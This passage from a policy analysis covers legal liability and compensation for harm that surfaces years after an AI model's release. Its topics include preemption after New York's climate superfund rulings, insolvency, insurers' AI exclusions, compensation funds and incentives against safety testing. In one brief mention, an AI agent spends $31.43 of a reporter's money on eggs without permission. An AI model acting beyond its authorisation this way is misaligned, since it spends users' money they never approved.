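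Sannes relied on a 2021 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected New York City's suit against five oil companies. The state argued that its act was different because it charged only for past emissions and so did not regulate anyone. Sannes disagreed, because having to pay compensation can influence conduct even when the harm is past. She found that the Clean Air Act governs emissions within the United States and does not authorize a state to charge for them this way, and that charges for foreign emissions would intrude on foreign affairs. She did not decide the plaintiffs' other constitutional arguments.

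Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result on 23 September in a suit by the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the act. He dismissed the government's remaining claims without deciding them, and the state filed a notice of appeal on 23 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *United States v. New York*.

Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments over Vermont's climate superfund law in March 2026 and promised to rule as soon as possible, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). The challengers also argue that the law violates due process, takes property without compensation and imposes an excessive fine, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*. In *Legal Challenges to Vermont’s Climate Superfund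 Law*, Pillsbury expected the state to send its first demands for payment by mid-2027.

Vermont's chances look poor because its federal courts must also follow the Second Circuit's decision. *The Future of Climate Superfund Laws*, a law-review comment, had predicted that New York and Vermont would probably lose in that circuit. The outcome is less certain in other states. For *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, Winters (2026) spoke to seven lawmakers from five other states, who thought the New York rulings had limited relevance to them. Those from Connecticut have less reason for confidence, because their state is also in the Second Circuit.

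The Supreme Court may settle the matter in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Colorado case about whether federal law blocks state-law claims over global emissions. The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026, and Ford considered the outcome uncertain after the argument (*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, 2026). More than two dozen similar claims could depend on it (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026). Winters reports that a decision may not come until spring 2027 and could end every state's attempt to charge fossil fuel companies for climate costs.

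### What the climate rulings mean for an AI law

The two New York judges based their rulings on the long history of federal control over interstate pollution, and neither decided whether a state may charge companies for past conduct that was lawful at the time. AI has no comparable federal history. Compensating injured people is traditionally a job for the states, and courts normally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in such areas. Sannes denied New York that presumption because of the history of federal control over pollution. A state that let injured patients sue an AI developer would have a much better claim to it.

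The states' position could change if Congress put a federal agency in charge of AI models. In February 2026, the EPA had withdrawn its main finding on the dangers of greenhouse gases, and New York argued that the agency could not deny that it had authority over emissions and still block state laws about them. Sannes replied that Congress had left the decision to the EPA, whatever it decided. AI developers could make a similar argument against state liability laws, even if the federal agency did very little.

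How a state calculates what companies owe also matters. New York counted emissions worldwide, which made it easy to portray the act as an attempt to govern global energy use. An AI law that charged developers according to their number of users worldwide would invite the same complaint. Charging them for injuries to the state's own residents would be safer, but it would require much better proof of what caused each injury.

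A federal law would avoid the preemption problem but would still be subject to the limits in *Eastern*. Suppose Congress passed a law in 2037 that expressly made the developer in the test case strictly liable for the injuries of March 2033. A constitutional challenge would probably fail, because the law would reach back ten years, compared with three decades or more in *Eastern*, and the developer would pay only for harm from its own model's code. The developer would have a better chance against a flat charge on every company that had published a coding model by 2027, since some of those companies would be paying for injuries they had nothing to do with. Even a valid law may come too late for anyone to collect from the developer itself. NEPACCO, for example, had sold its assets six years before Congress passed Superfund.

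## Insolvency, insurance and compensation funds

Winning a lawsuit would not help the patients in the test case if the developer could not pay. By 2036 it might have gone bankrupt or closed. The patients could then collect only from its insurer, another company that shares the liability, or a fund set up beforehand.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. He may therefore take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and take too little care over it. He also has little reason to insure himself, since seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

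In Shavell's model, a firm puts effort worth *x* into care, and an accident that costs *L* then happens with probability *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A strictly liable firm with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)A* instead, so it takes too little care. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing after an accident. This leads some firms to take the required care even though their assets are smaller than *L*, but the poorest firms take too little care under either rule.

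Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion in damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. The table assumes the developer is worth $800 billion.

| | Safer release | More profitable release |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in a disaster | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
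| Expected damage (1% of that) | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under negligence, if only the safer release is reasonable | Nothing | $8 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would cost it everything. Under negligence, the safer release saves it $8 billion. Even if the safer release only cut the chance of a negligence verdict from 90% to 40%, it would still be worth $4 billion to the developer. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could argue for more testing as protection against bankruptcy, an argument they would not have under strict liability.

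Another of his examples illustrates the limits of this incentive. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and must choose one of three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Cost plus expected damage | Cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
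| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme. If negligence law required the advanced programme, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the law required the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer would find it cheaper to run the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. On his figures, the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one, unless managers fear bankruptcy more than those figures reflect.

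The best reply in defence of strict liability is Weil's point about the decision whether to release a model at all. Suppose the safer release in the trillion-dollar example would produce total benefits of $6 billion, including the developer's own, and expected damage of $10 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing and would go ahead, unless a court treated the release itself as careless. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $8 billion and would hold back.

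Compulsory insurance would strengthen this reply. A strictly liable developer with full cover would pay a premium of about $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, so it would have to take the whole difference in risk into account. Shavell shows that this works if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. If it cannot, compulsory cover may make the developer less careful, because the premium stays the same however careful it is and the insurer bears the loss. An insurer can check whether a developer ran a particular test, but can't easily tell how hard its staff looked for problems. No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so compulsory insurance suits large accidents better than catastrophes.

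Economists also disagree about whether negligence leads firms near insolvency to take more care than strict liability does. Shavell assumed that care requires effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, a firm that cannot pay in full may take more care under strict liability than under negligence. Safety testing costs money, so Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is less secure than the trillion-dollar example suggests.

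### Asbestos claims after bankruptcy

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its ordinary debts, but it faced about 16,000 asbestos suits and expected tens of thousands more, many from people who were not yet ill. If the court had divided the company's assets among its existing creditors, people who became ill later would have received nothing.

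Johns-Manville's reorganisation plan moved all present and future asbestos claims to a trust, which received cash, insurance money and shares in the company. In return, claimants could no longer sue the company. The trust opened in 1988 and was soon short of money. Johns-Manville added $520 million, and the trust changed how it handled claims. From 1995 it paid 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%. It was still evaluating claims in 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice.

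Nearly 100 companies filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos in the three decades after 1982, and many of them set up trusts to pay claims. A trust works out what a claim is worth and pays a set percentage of that value, so that some money remains for people who fall ill later. In June 2023 the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) lowered its percentage from 8% to 7% after reviewing its assets and the number, timing and value of expected claims. Someone with a $100,000 claim would therefore receive $7,000. Workers who handled several companies' products can often collect from several trusts.

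Patients injured by an AI model might do worse than the asbestos workers compensated by the Johns-Manville trust. Johns-Manville had a valuable business that could keep funding the trust, whereas a failed AI company may have little except rented computers and outdated models. Doctors could also estimate how many asbestos workers would fall ill, but nobody could make a similar estimate for an undiscovered flaw.

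Suppose the developer in the test case closes in 2031, two years before the attack. Its lenders and suppliers take what is left. The patients have not been injured yet, so they have no claim. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, people can sue a company for three years after it dissolves. A company that dissolves under court supervision must also set money aside for unknown claims that are likely to surface within five years, or up to ten if the court extends the period. But the company estimates those claims from what it knows at the time, and in 2031 this developer knows of no flaw. A developer could also move its valuable business into another company before closing, leaving claimants to sue a company with no assets.

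### Which insurer would pay

Insurance can outlast the company that bought it, depending on the type of policy. An occurrence-based policy covers injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the claim comes decades later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy period, usually only if the mistake behind them happened after a "retroactive date" named in the policy. Most general liability policies are occurrence-based, while most policies for professional mistakes, including mistakes by software companies, are claims-made.

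Suppose the developer in the test case buys a new policy every January, and the patients sue in September 2036.

| Developer's last insured year | Occurrence-based policies | Claims-made policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 or later | The 2033 insurer pays | The 2036 insurer pays, if the retroactive date is no later than January 2027 |
| 2034 | The 2033 insurer pays | Nobody pays, unless the developer bought an extension that lasts until the claim |
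| 2030 | Nobody pays | Nobody pays, unless the developer bought an extension of almost six years |

The 2027 policy pays nothing in any row, because nobody was injured and nobody sued that year. A law that only required developers to be insured when they released a model would not help these patients. To help them, the law would have to require cover in later years too, or a special policy for all harm from a particular version, whenever that harm occurred.

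Occurrence-based cover is better for people who discover the cause late, if someone can find the old policy and the insurer still exists. But the 2033 policy has a limit, and everyone the flaw injured that year may have to share it. For gradual injuries, such as kidney damage from years of slightly excessive doses, the parties would also argue about which year's policy applies. In some asbestos cases, courts held every insurer liable whose policy was in force between the worker's first exposure and his diagnosis. Insurers paid under policies they had sold decades earlier, which helps explain why they prefer claims-made policies for such risks.

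### How insurers treat AI in 2026

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that, until recently, most commercial policies did not mention AI and so covered it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". They now worry that one mistake could lead to thousands of identical claims, as when an AI vision system on a production line passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices. They also have little history of losses on which to base prices. In the test case, the same check is missing from programs at several companies, so an insurer that covered all of those companies could face all their claims at once.

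In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Its definition of generative AI includes models that produce code. Another, CG 35 08, removes bodily injury and property damage from a company's cover for its products and finished work, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

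By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure does not measure how many customers have one. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler in July that this might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

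Replacement cover is scarce. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) reported that no "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer on state-approved terms) replaced what the exclusions removed. Some British insurers now cover AI expressly instead of excluding it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to develop an American market.

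To win against the firm that sold the hospital software, or against the developer, the patients might have to prove that an AI model wrote the faulty code. If the defendant's 2033 policy contained the CG 40 47 exclusion, the same evidence would help the insurer refuse to pay. The defendant could argue that the injuries arose from the attack, but courts often read "arising out of" broadly. The terms in force in 2033 would decide the matter, even if the firm's policy had no AI exclusion when it wrote the code in 2029 and one was added only at a later renewal.

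Even the largest developers may not have enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one. Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings, because shareholders can sue over omissions. But Sellers also notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

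### Securing the money in advance

Lawmakers could require someone to provide money for compensation, or at least promise it, before anyone is hurt. The main arrangements differ in who pays and in how well they work when harm surfaces years after deployment.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When they pay | If harm appears after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer or deployer | Every year | An insurer pays only if a suitable policy is in force |
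| Bond or deposit | The developer | Before release | Money is available only if the regulator still holds it |
| American nuclear scheme | The reactor's insurer, then all reactor operators | Premiums every year, the rest after an accident | After the most serious accidents, victims have three years from learning the cause |
| American vaccine fund | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax | At each sale | Victims have three years from the first symptom |
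| Shared residual liability | Other leading AI companies | After the responsible company runs out of money | It depends on which companies still exist and count as members |

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) proposes compulsory insurance for open weights. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic damage, whoever misused the model, if they published the weights or failed to protect them from theft. Premiums would depend on how much the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and developers without insurance would face severe criminal penalties.

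This proposal would make a developer consider the danger before publishing the weights. The insurer would have much less influence afterwards. It could raise the premium if people found new ways to misuse the model, but the developer could not recall the copies and might no longer exist to pay. The insurer would therefore need to charge for all future years at the start, which is close to asking for a deposit. The patients in the test case would receive nothing under this proposal, because their injuries fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

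A deposit does not have to be renewed, and it can grow. If it earned 4% a year above inflation, $46 million paid in 2027 would be worth about $100 million in 2047. But many small developers could not afford it. Shavell (2005) made a similar objection to rules that require companies to own enough to pay for the worst possible accident. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but because accidents are rare, its expected damage might be only $100,000. The rule would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* concludes that both kinds of requirement can keep poorer companies out of activities they ought to be able to pursue.

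Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must hold about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. The insurance and contributions together provide more than $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

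Price-Anderson deals with delayed harm unusually well. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a company cannot use a time limit as a defence if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Congress removed an outer limit of 20 years in 1988. However, the rule applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares the accident extraordinary, which it declined to do after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The promise from other operators is also credible because there are fewer than 100 American reactors, all licensed, and an operator cannot quietly abandon one, whereas an AI company can disappear much more easily.

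In 1986, Congress created a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries. Buyers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, and injured people can claim without proving that anyone was careless. In return, manufacturers receive broad protection from lawsuits. The fund can pay for harm that appears 20 years after a dose if the victim can prove the cause, but people must claim within three years of the first symptom, even if nobody has yet connected it with the vaccine. Under this rule, the patients in the test case would again have learned the cause three months too late. The separate American programme for emergency countermeasures, which has handled claims over COVID-19 vaccines, gives people only one year from the dose to claim.

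Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault funds as a way to compensate people quickly for harm from AI agents. They would be particularly useful for losses too small to justify a lawsuit, as in Haykel's example of an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A fund would discourage carelessness only if careless companies paid more into it. It would also need something to tax, and open models can be downloaded for free. Lawmakers could tax subscriptions and cloud computing instead, but then users of hosted models would pay for much of the harm from open ones. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts whether public money should support private technological risks that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce a public good.

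### Making other AI companies pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading companies should pay the rest, each in proportion to the risk it poses. A formula could estimate that risk from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He bases the scheme on the guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

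Suppose one company owes $50 billion and can pay only $20 billion. Three others, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk, would cover the $30 billion shortfall by paying $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. Friedman expects that the prospect of such payments would make companies monitor their rivals, share safety tools and agree on audits. Each would also have a reason to become safer, since that would reduce its share.

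One objection is that a company might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would owe nothing until the company had spent everything it had. He admits that bankrupting a company could be unwise if it were close to an important safety discovery, so he also considers a fixed threshold, or treating the rivals' payments as a loan. He adds that companies already take excessive risks at the public's expense when they cannot pay for the damage.

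Friedman does not settle how membership would work when harm surfaces long after a model's release. Several of the leading companies of 2027 might be gone by 2047, but if the members were instead the leading companies of 2047, some would have to pay for a model released before they existed. They could not have monitored its developer, and they could raise a version of the objection that succeeded in *Eastern Enterprises*, that the burden was out of proportion to their involvement. A more defensible rule would charge each year's members for that year's releases and collect part of the money immediately.

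Friedman's scheme also depends on a court first finding someone liable, as he acknowledges. It would not help people who had missed a deadline or could not trace the model. It also would not cover the test case, where the harm is serious but not catastrophic.

### Developers out of reach

All these arrangements are harder to apply to a foreign developer, and the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. If the developer in the test case were Chinese, the patients would first have to persuade an American court that it had authority over the company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear a suit against an English manufacturer by a worker whose hand was injured in New Jersey by one of its machines. The manufacturer had used an American distributor but had not aimed its business at New Jersey in particular.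 A developer that posts weights for the whole world could likewise argue that it had not aimed its business at any particular state.

Even if the patients won, they would have to find assets to seize. A large company with customers abroad may have money or property in the United States, but a small laboratory may not. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment, although they have enforced some. Suing a university group or an anonymous volunteer could be just as futile, whatever country they are in.

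The problem extends beyond American victims of Chinese models. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

A country can require its own developers to have insurance before they publish weights, but people can still download models from uninsured foreign developers. The requirement could push users towards those models by making domestic ones more expensive or less common. Removing uninsured models from download sites would reduce this effect but also remove most of the work of small developers and researchers.

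A country can more easily impose the insurance requirement on companies that use models for dangerous work within its borders. A law could require hospitals to buy software only from sellers whose insurance covers AI-written code. Sellers would then have a reason to prefer a model whose developer could share the cost of a claim. If a seller chose a free model from a developer beyond the court's reach, the seller's insurer would bear the loss and would probably charge more for the risk.

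In the test case, the firm would need an occurrence-based policy in 2033 without an AI exclusion. The firm might have closed in 2031 while the hospital kept using its software, so the law would have to make the hospital either take over the insurance or stop using the software. If the firm had no such policy and the hospital kept using the software without one, only a public fund could pay the patients, much as Superfund's trust pays to clean up sites with no solvent owner.

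## How late liability changes what developers do

The rules on late claims also affect how much care a developer takes before release. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. That reason weakens if claims may come many years later, when the victims may have lost their evidence and the developer may have closed.

### Expected liability on the day of release

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much it weakens. For a developer that cares only about money, expected liability at release is:

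*E = h × D × q × s ÷ (1 + r)^t*

Here *h* is the chance that the model causes harm, *D* is the damage, *q* is the chance that the victims can prove their case, and *s* is the chance that the developer still exists and can pay. The harm occurs after *t* years, and *r* is the developer's discount rate. At a rate of 10%, the developer treats $110 due next year like $100 due today.

A hypothetical model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in year 12. The victims would have a 50% chance of proving their case, and the developer has a 60% chance of still being in business then.

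| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of $10 billion in damage | $200 million |
| Discounted at 10% a year for 12 years | $63.7 million |
| 50% chance of proof | $31.9 million |
| 60% chance that the developer survives | $19.1 million |

The developer therefore takes into account less than a tenth of the harm it expects to cause. Under a ten-year statute of repose, it takes none of the harm into account, because the right to sue expires two years before anyone is hurt.

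Suppose extra testing would cost $30 million and halve the risk. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the developer only $9.6 million in expected liability, so the developer would skip it.

Some of this gap is reasonable, since most people give a loss in twelve years less weight than a loss today. But a government that discounted future losses at 3% a year would still value the expected harm at about $140 million, seven times the developer's figure.

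Several reforms from earlier sections would raise the developer's expected liability. If better records increased the chance of proof to 90%, it would be $34.4 million. Guaranteed payment alone, for example through insurance, would raise it to $31.9 million, and both reforms together would raise it to $57.4 million. Discounting accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. Only a charge that the developer pays at or near release, such as a deposit or a risk-based premium, would avoid that discounting.

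Courts could instead award extra damages to make up for the cases in which the developer pays nothing. If the chance of payment is 30%, courts would have to multiply the award by more than three, to about $33 billion. Few developers could pay that, so the chance of payment would fall again.

The formula assumes that a surviving developer can pay the full $10 billion, but a smaller company would treat its own assets as the most it could lose. It also ignores managers, who may expect to leave long before year 12. On the other hand, companies care about their reputations, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which fear of reputational harm from lawsuits deterred companies more than the damages did.

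The formula also covers only one late harm, but a model that writes insecure code will probably cause some harm in its first year too. A developer has good reason to test for faults that would soon embarrass it, and the same tests may catch faults that would otherwise surface late. Weak incentives matter most for dangers that are likely to appear only after a long time, such as those that depend on later fine-tuning.

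### Expecting the law to change

A law passed in 2037 cannot make a developer more careful in 2027 unless the developer anticipates it. The Supreme Court had this limit in mind when it hesitated to justify the black lung law by deterrence. In the example, a developer protected by a ten-year statute of repose sees its expected liability rise from zero to $5.7 million if it believes there is a 30% chance that the legislature will revive expired claims.

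This possibility is central to the economic case for retroactive rules. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other business uncertainty in many ways. A company that builds a factory bears the risk, without compensation, that customers will lose interest in its product. By the same reasoning, it can bear the risk that lawmakers will start charging for its pollution.

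In *Legal Transitions*, Adler summarises the argument that protecting past investments from a desirable new rule weakens companies' incentive to anticipate it. Applying the rule fully retroactively might even be justified, and companies could insure against the risk. An AI developer that expected to be liable for insecure code one day would start fixing the problem before any law required it.

The argument works only if companies can predict the law fairly well and the law tends to improve. Neither is certain for AI. A developer might expect a future Congress to shield AI companies from lawsuits and therefore take less care.

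Insurance against legal change is also largely unavailable, Shavell observes in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, because one new law can impose losses on many companies at once. An insurer can spread the cost of factory fires, which rarely happen together, but not the cost of a statute that affects all its customers on the same day. Shavell's model therefore supports softer changes, which make companies pay less than the full amount of the harm. Softer changes would matter most to a small developer that a single large bill could ruin.

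Shavell (2008) argues that past compliance with a rule can reduce the benefit of changing it. For example, a factory may have bought a filter that removes 90% of its smoke, as the law required. If a filter that removes 95% later becomes available at the same price, a new factory should buy the better one, but the old factory would have to pay the full price again to remove another 5%, which may not be worthwhile. Shavell concludes that legal rules should be more stable than they would be if lawmakers ignored what people had already done to comply.

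That reasoning applies to a developer that has built expensive safeguards into a hosted model. It applies less to published weights, since extending a new testing rule to copies the developer cannot change would achieve nothing. A new rule about who pays for harm could still influence later releases if it convinced developers that lawmakers were willing to legislate retroactively.

### Reasons not to test

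So far, the formula has treated testing as a way to reduce risk, but testing also produces evidence that victims can use. Claimants must prove general causation, so a company that never studies whether its product can cause an injury may leave them without proof. Wendy Wagner discussed this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) explains why a company may rationally decide against testing its products and disclosing the results. Ramakrishnan cites both papers.

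Ramakrishnan argues that market pressure already discourages AI developers from looking for dangers in their systems, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. Test results can help claimants prove causation and can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a $5 million test would cut the risk in the example from 2% to 1.5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. If the test results also raised the victims' chance of proving their case from 50% to 80%, the developer would spend $5 million on the test and its expected liability would still rise from $19.1 million to $22.9 million. With these figures, a test reduces expected liability only if it lowers the risk by more than 37.5%, to below 1.25%.

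Delay makes the problem worse because the developer's own files may be the only remaining evidence of its conduct after twelve years. But ignorance protects an open-weight developer less than it protected chemical companies. Anyone who has the weights can test the model, so the developer cannot keep claimants from learning what the model does, though it can still avoid creating evidence of what it knew.

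The early chatbot suits show that a developer's safety record can be used both against it and in its defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenage boy who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had released its model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and had published a scorecard showing that the model had passed. A company with no safety researchers would have had no internal objections for the family to cite, but also no tests to cite in its defence.

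Medical devices offer some evidence that disclosure affects lawsuits. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it also ran a non-public reporting system covering 100 product categories. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. They also note that lawyers advise device makers to be cautious about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault could have the same worry. This evidence does not show that device companies tested less, and the FDA's reporting rules limited their freedom to stay silent.

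Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to test may be particularly strong in AI, which has no rules like those that let an agency demand tests of chemicals. California and New York now require the most advanced developers to disclose some of their safety protocols, but disclosing a protocol is a smaller burden than running tests an agency has chosen.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution to the problem at best. Claimants would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but evidence that a developer behaved badly would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Proof of causation would also become more dangerous to the developer, because it might be enough on its own to establish liability.

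### How missing logs can reward open release

The same logic applies to the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing the weights, the riskier form of release, can lead to less liability because the developer has no logs that could help prove causation.

The next table keeps the $10 billion loss in year 12, the 60% chance of survival and the 10% discount rate. It assumes that open release doubles the risk but makes the cause much harder to prove.

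| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 2% |
| Expected harm, undiscounted | $100 million | $200 million |
| Chance of proving the cause | 80% | 30% |
| Expected liability under strict liability | $15.3 million | $11.5 million |
| Chance that a court finds the release careless | 20% | 80% |
| Expected liability under negligence | $3.1 million | $9.2 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $3.8 million by choosing the release that causes twice the expected harm. Under negligence, the greater chance that a court will call that release careless here outweighs the benefit of the missing logs. Ramakrishnan treats this as another reason to prefer negligence.

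His conclusion depends on how courts view open release. If courts had the same chance of finding either release careless, say 50%, expected liability would be $7.6 million for the hosted model and $5.7 million for the open one, and the perverse incentive would return. That could easily happen, since a court should also count the public benefits of open weights.

The incentive to give a model away rather than host it is probably modest. A few million dollars is small compared with the revenue a company may gain or lose by releasing it. Hosting also lets a developer cut off a dangerous user before harm occurs, and the logs may clear the developer of blame. The missing-log problem may have more effect on how long developers of hosted models keep their logs, because deleting old ones costs almost nothing.

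### Making it pay to look

If the law required the test, a developer could no longer gain by skipping it. In the earlier example, running the $5 million test left the developer $8.8 million worse off, including the extra liability. If the fine for skipping it were $20 million and an inspector had a 50% chance of noticing within a year, the expected fine would be worth about $9.1 million today. That is slightly more than the $8.8 million, even though the fine is tiny compared with the possible damage. A prompt fine works because the developer will almost certainly still exist to pay it, and a year of discounting reduces it only slightly.

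Ramakrishnan wants regulation in which government bodies or credibly neutral experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. But a regulator can only require tests that somebody has thought of. Society still depends on a developer's own staff to look for unfamiliar dangers, and they will look harder if what they find does not automatically hurt the company.

Lawmakers could encourage safety testing by limiting how the results can be used in court. A broad rule might exclude the results altogether, but it would deprive people who sue years later of evidence they could not replace. A narrower rule could let claimants use the results to prove causation but not to seek punitive damages, provided that the developer had reported the results promptly and acted on them. The developer would lose that protection if it found a serious fault and released the model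 unchanged.

Berger proposed removing the reward for ignorance by no longer requiring plaintiffs to prove general causation. This would put pressure on companies that had failed to investigate their products, though some might have to pay for injuries they did not cause.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation also reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability under existing law, because courts can use voluntary standards to decide what reasonable care requires. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain.

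In the example, the test would pay for itself if its record gave the developer a 40% chance of defeating a claim it would otherwise lose. Expected liability would then drop to $13.8 million, so a $5 million test would save $5.3 million. But a careful developer has more to gain from good records than a careless one, and nuclear operators cannot choose to keep no records. Kierans and colleagues therefore make a better case that documentation helps responsible companies than that irresponsible companies will produce it voluntarily.

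*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger reward. Developers could choose to seek certification from competing private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be certified and protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

If the standard required developers to monitor how people use their models, it would also offset the advantage of having no logs. Ball acknowledges that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use, and he leaves open how a certification scheme should treat them. The main difficulty for late harm is that a certificate from 2027 might still block a claim in 2036, after it had become clear that the certifier had missed something important. Lawmakers could limit the protection to dangers the certifier had examined, which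 would give developers a reason to disclose more to the certifier. In the test case, the attackers were not the developer's customers and did not use its model, so the patients could argue that the protection did not apply to their claim.

Under Superfund law, anyone who buys contaminated land can become liable as its current owner, which gives builders a reason to choose clean farmland over an old factory site. In 2002, Congress protected buyers who investigate a site before buying it and take reasonable steps to deal with what they find. An AI law could similarly limit the liability of a firm that tests an old open model before building on it. Without that protection, a firm might train a new model just to avoid liability for another developer's faults.

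### Avoidance and care in hazardous industries

Economists have examined whether liability makes companies more careful or better at avoiding payment. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. A company facing large damages has a strong reason to avoid paying, and the delay gives it many ways to do so. For example, it can hand its most dangerous work to a small separate company, which may close before any workers fall ill.

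Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether larger companies were moving liability risks into small firms, using a regression analysis of small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They link the pattern of entry to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Entry by small manufacturers was especially pronounced in sectors with high potential liability for workers' long-term illnesses. This evidence is indirect, since small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons.

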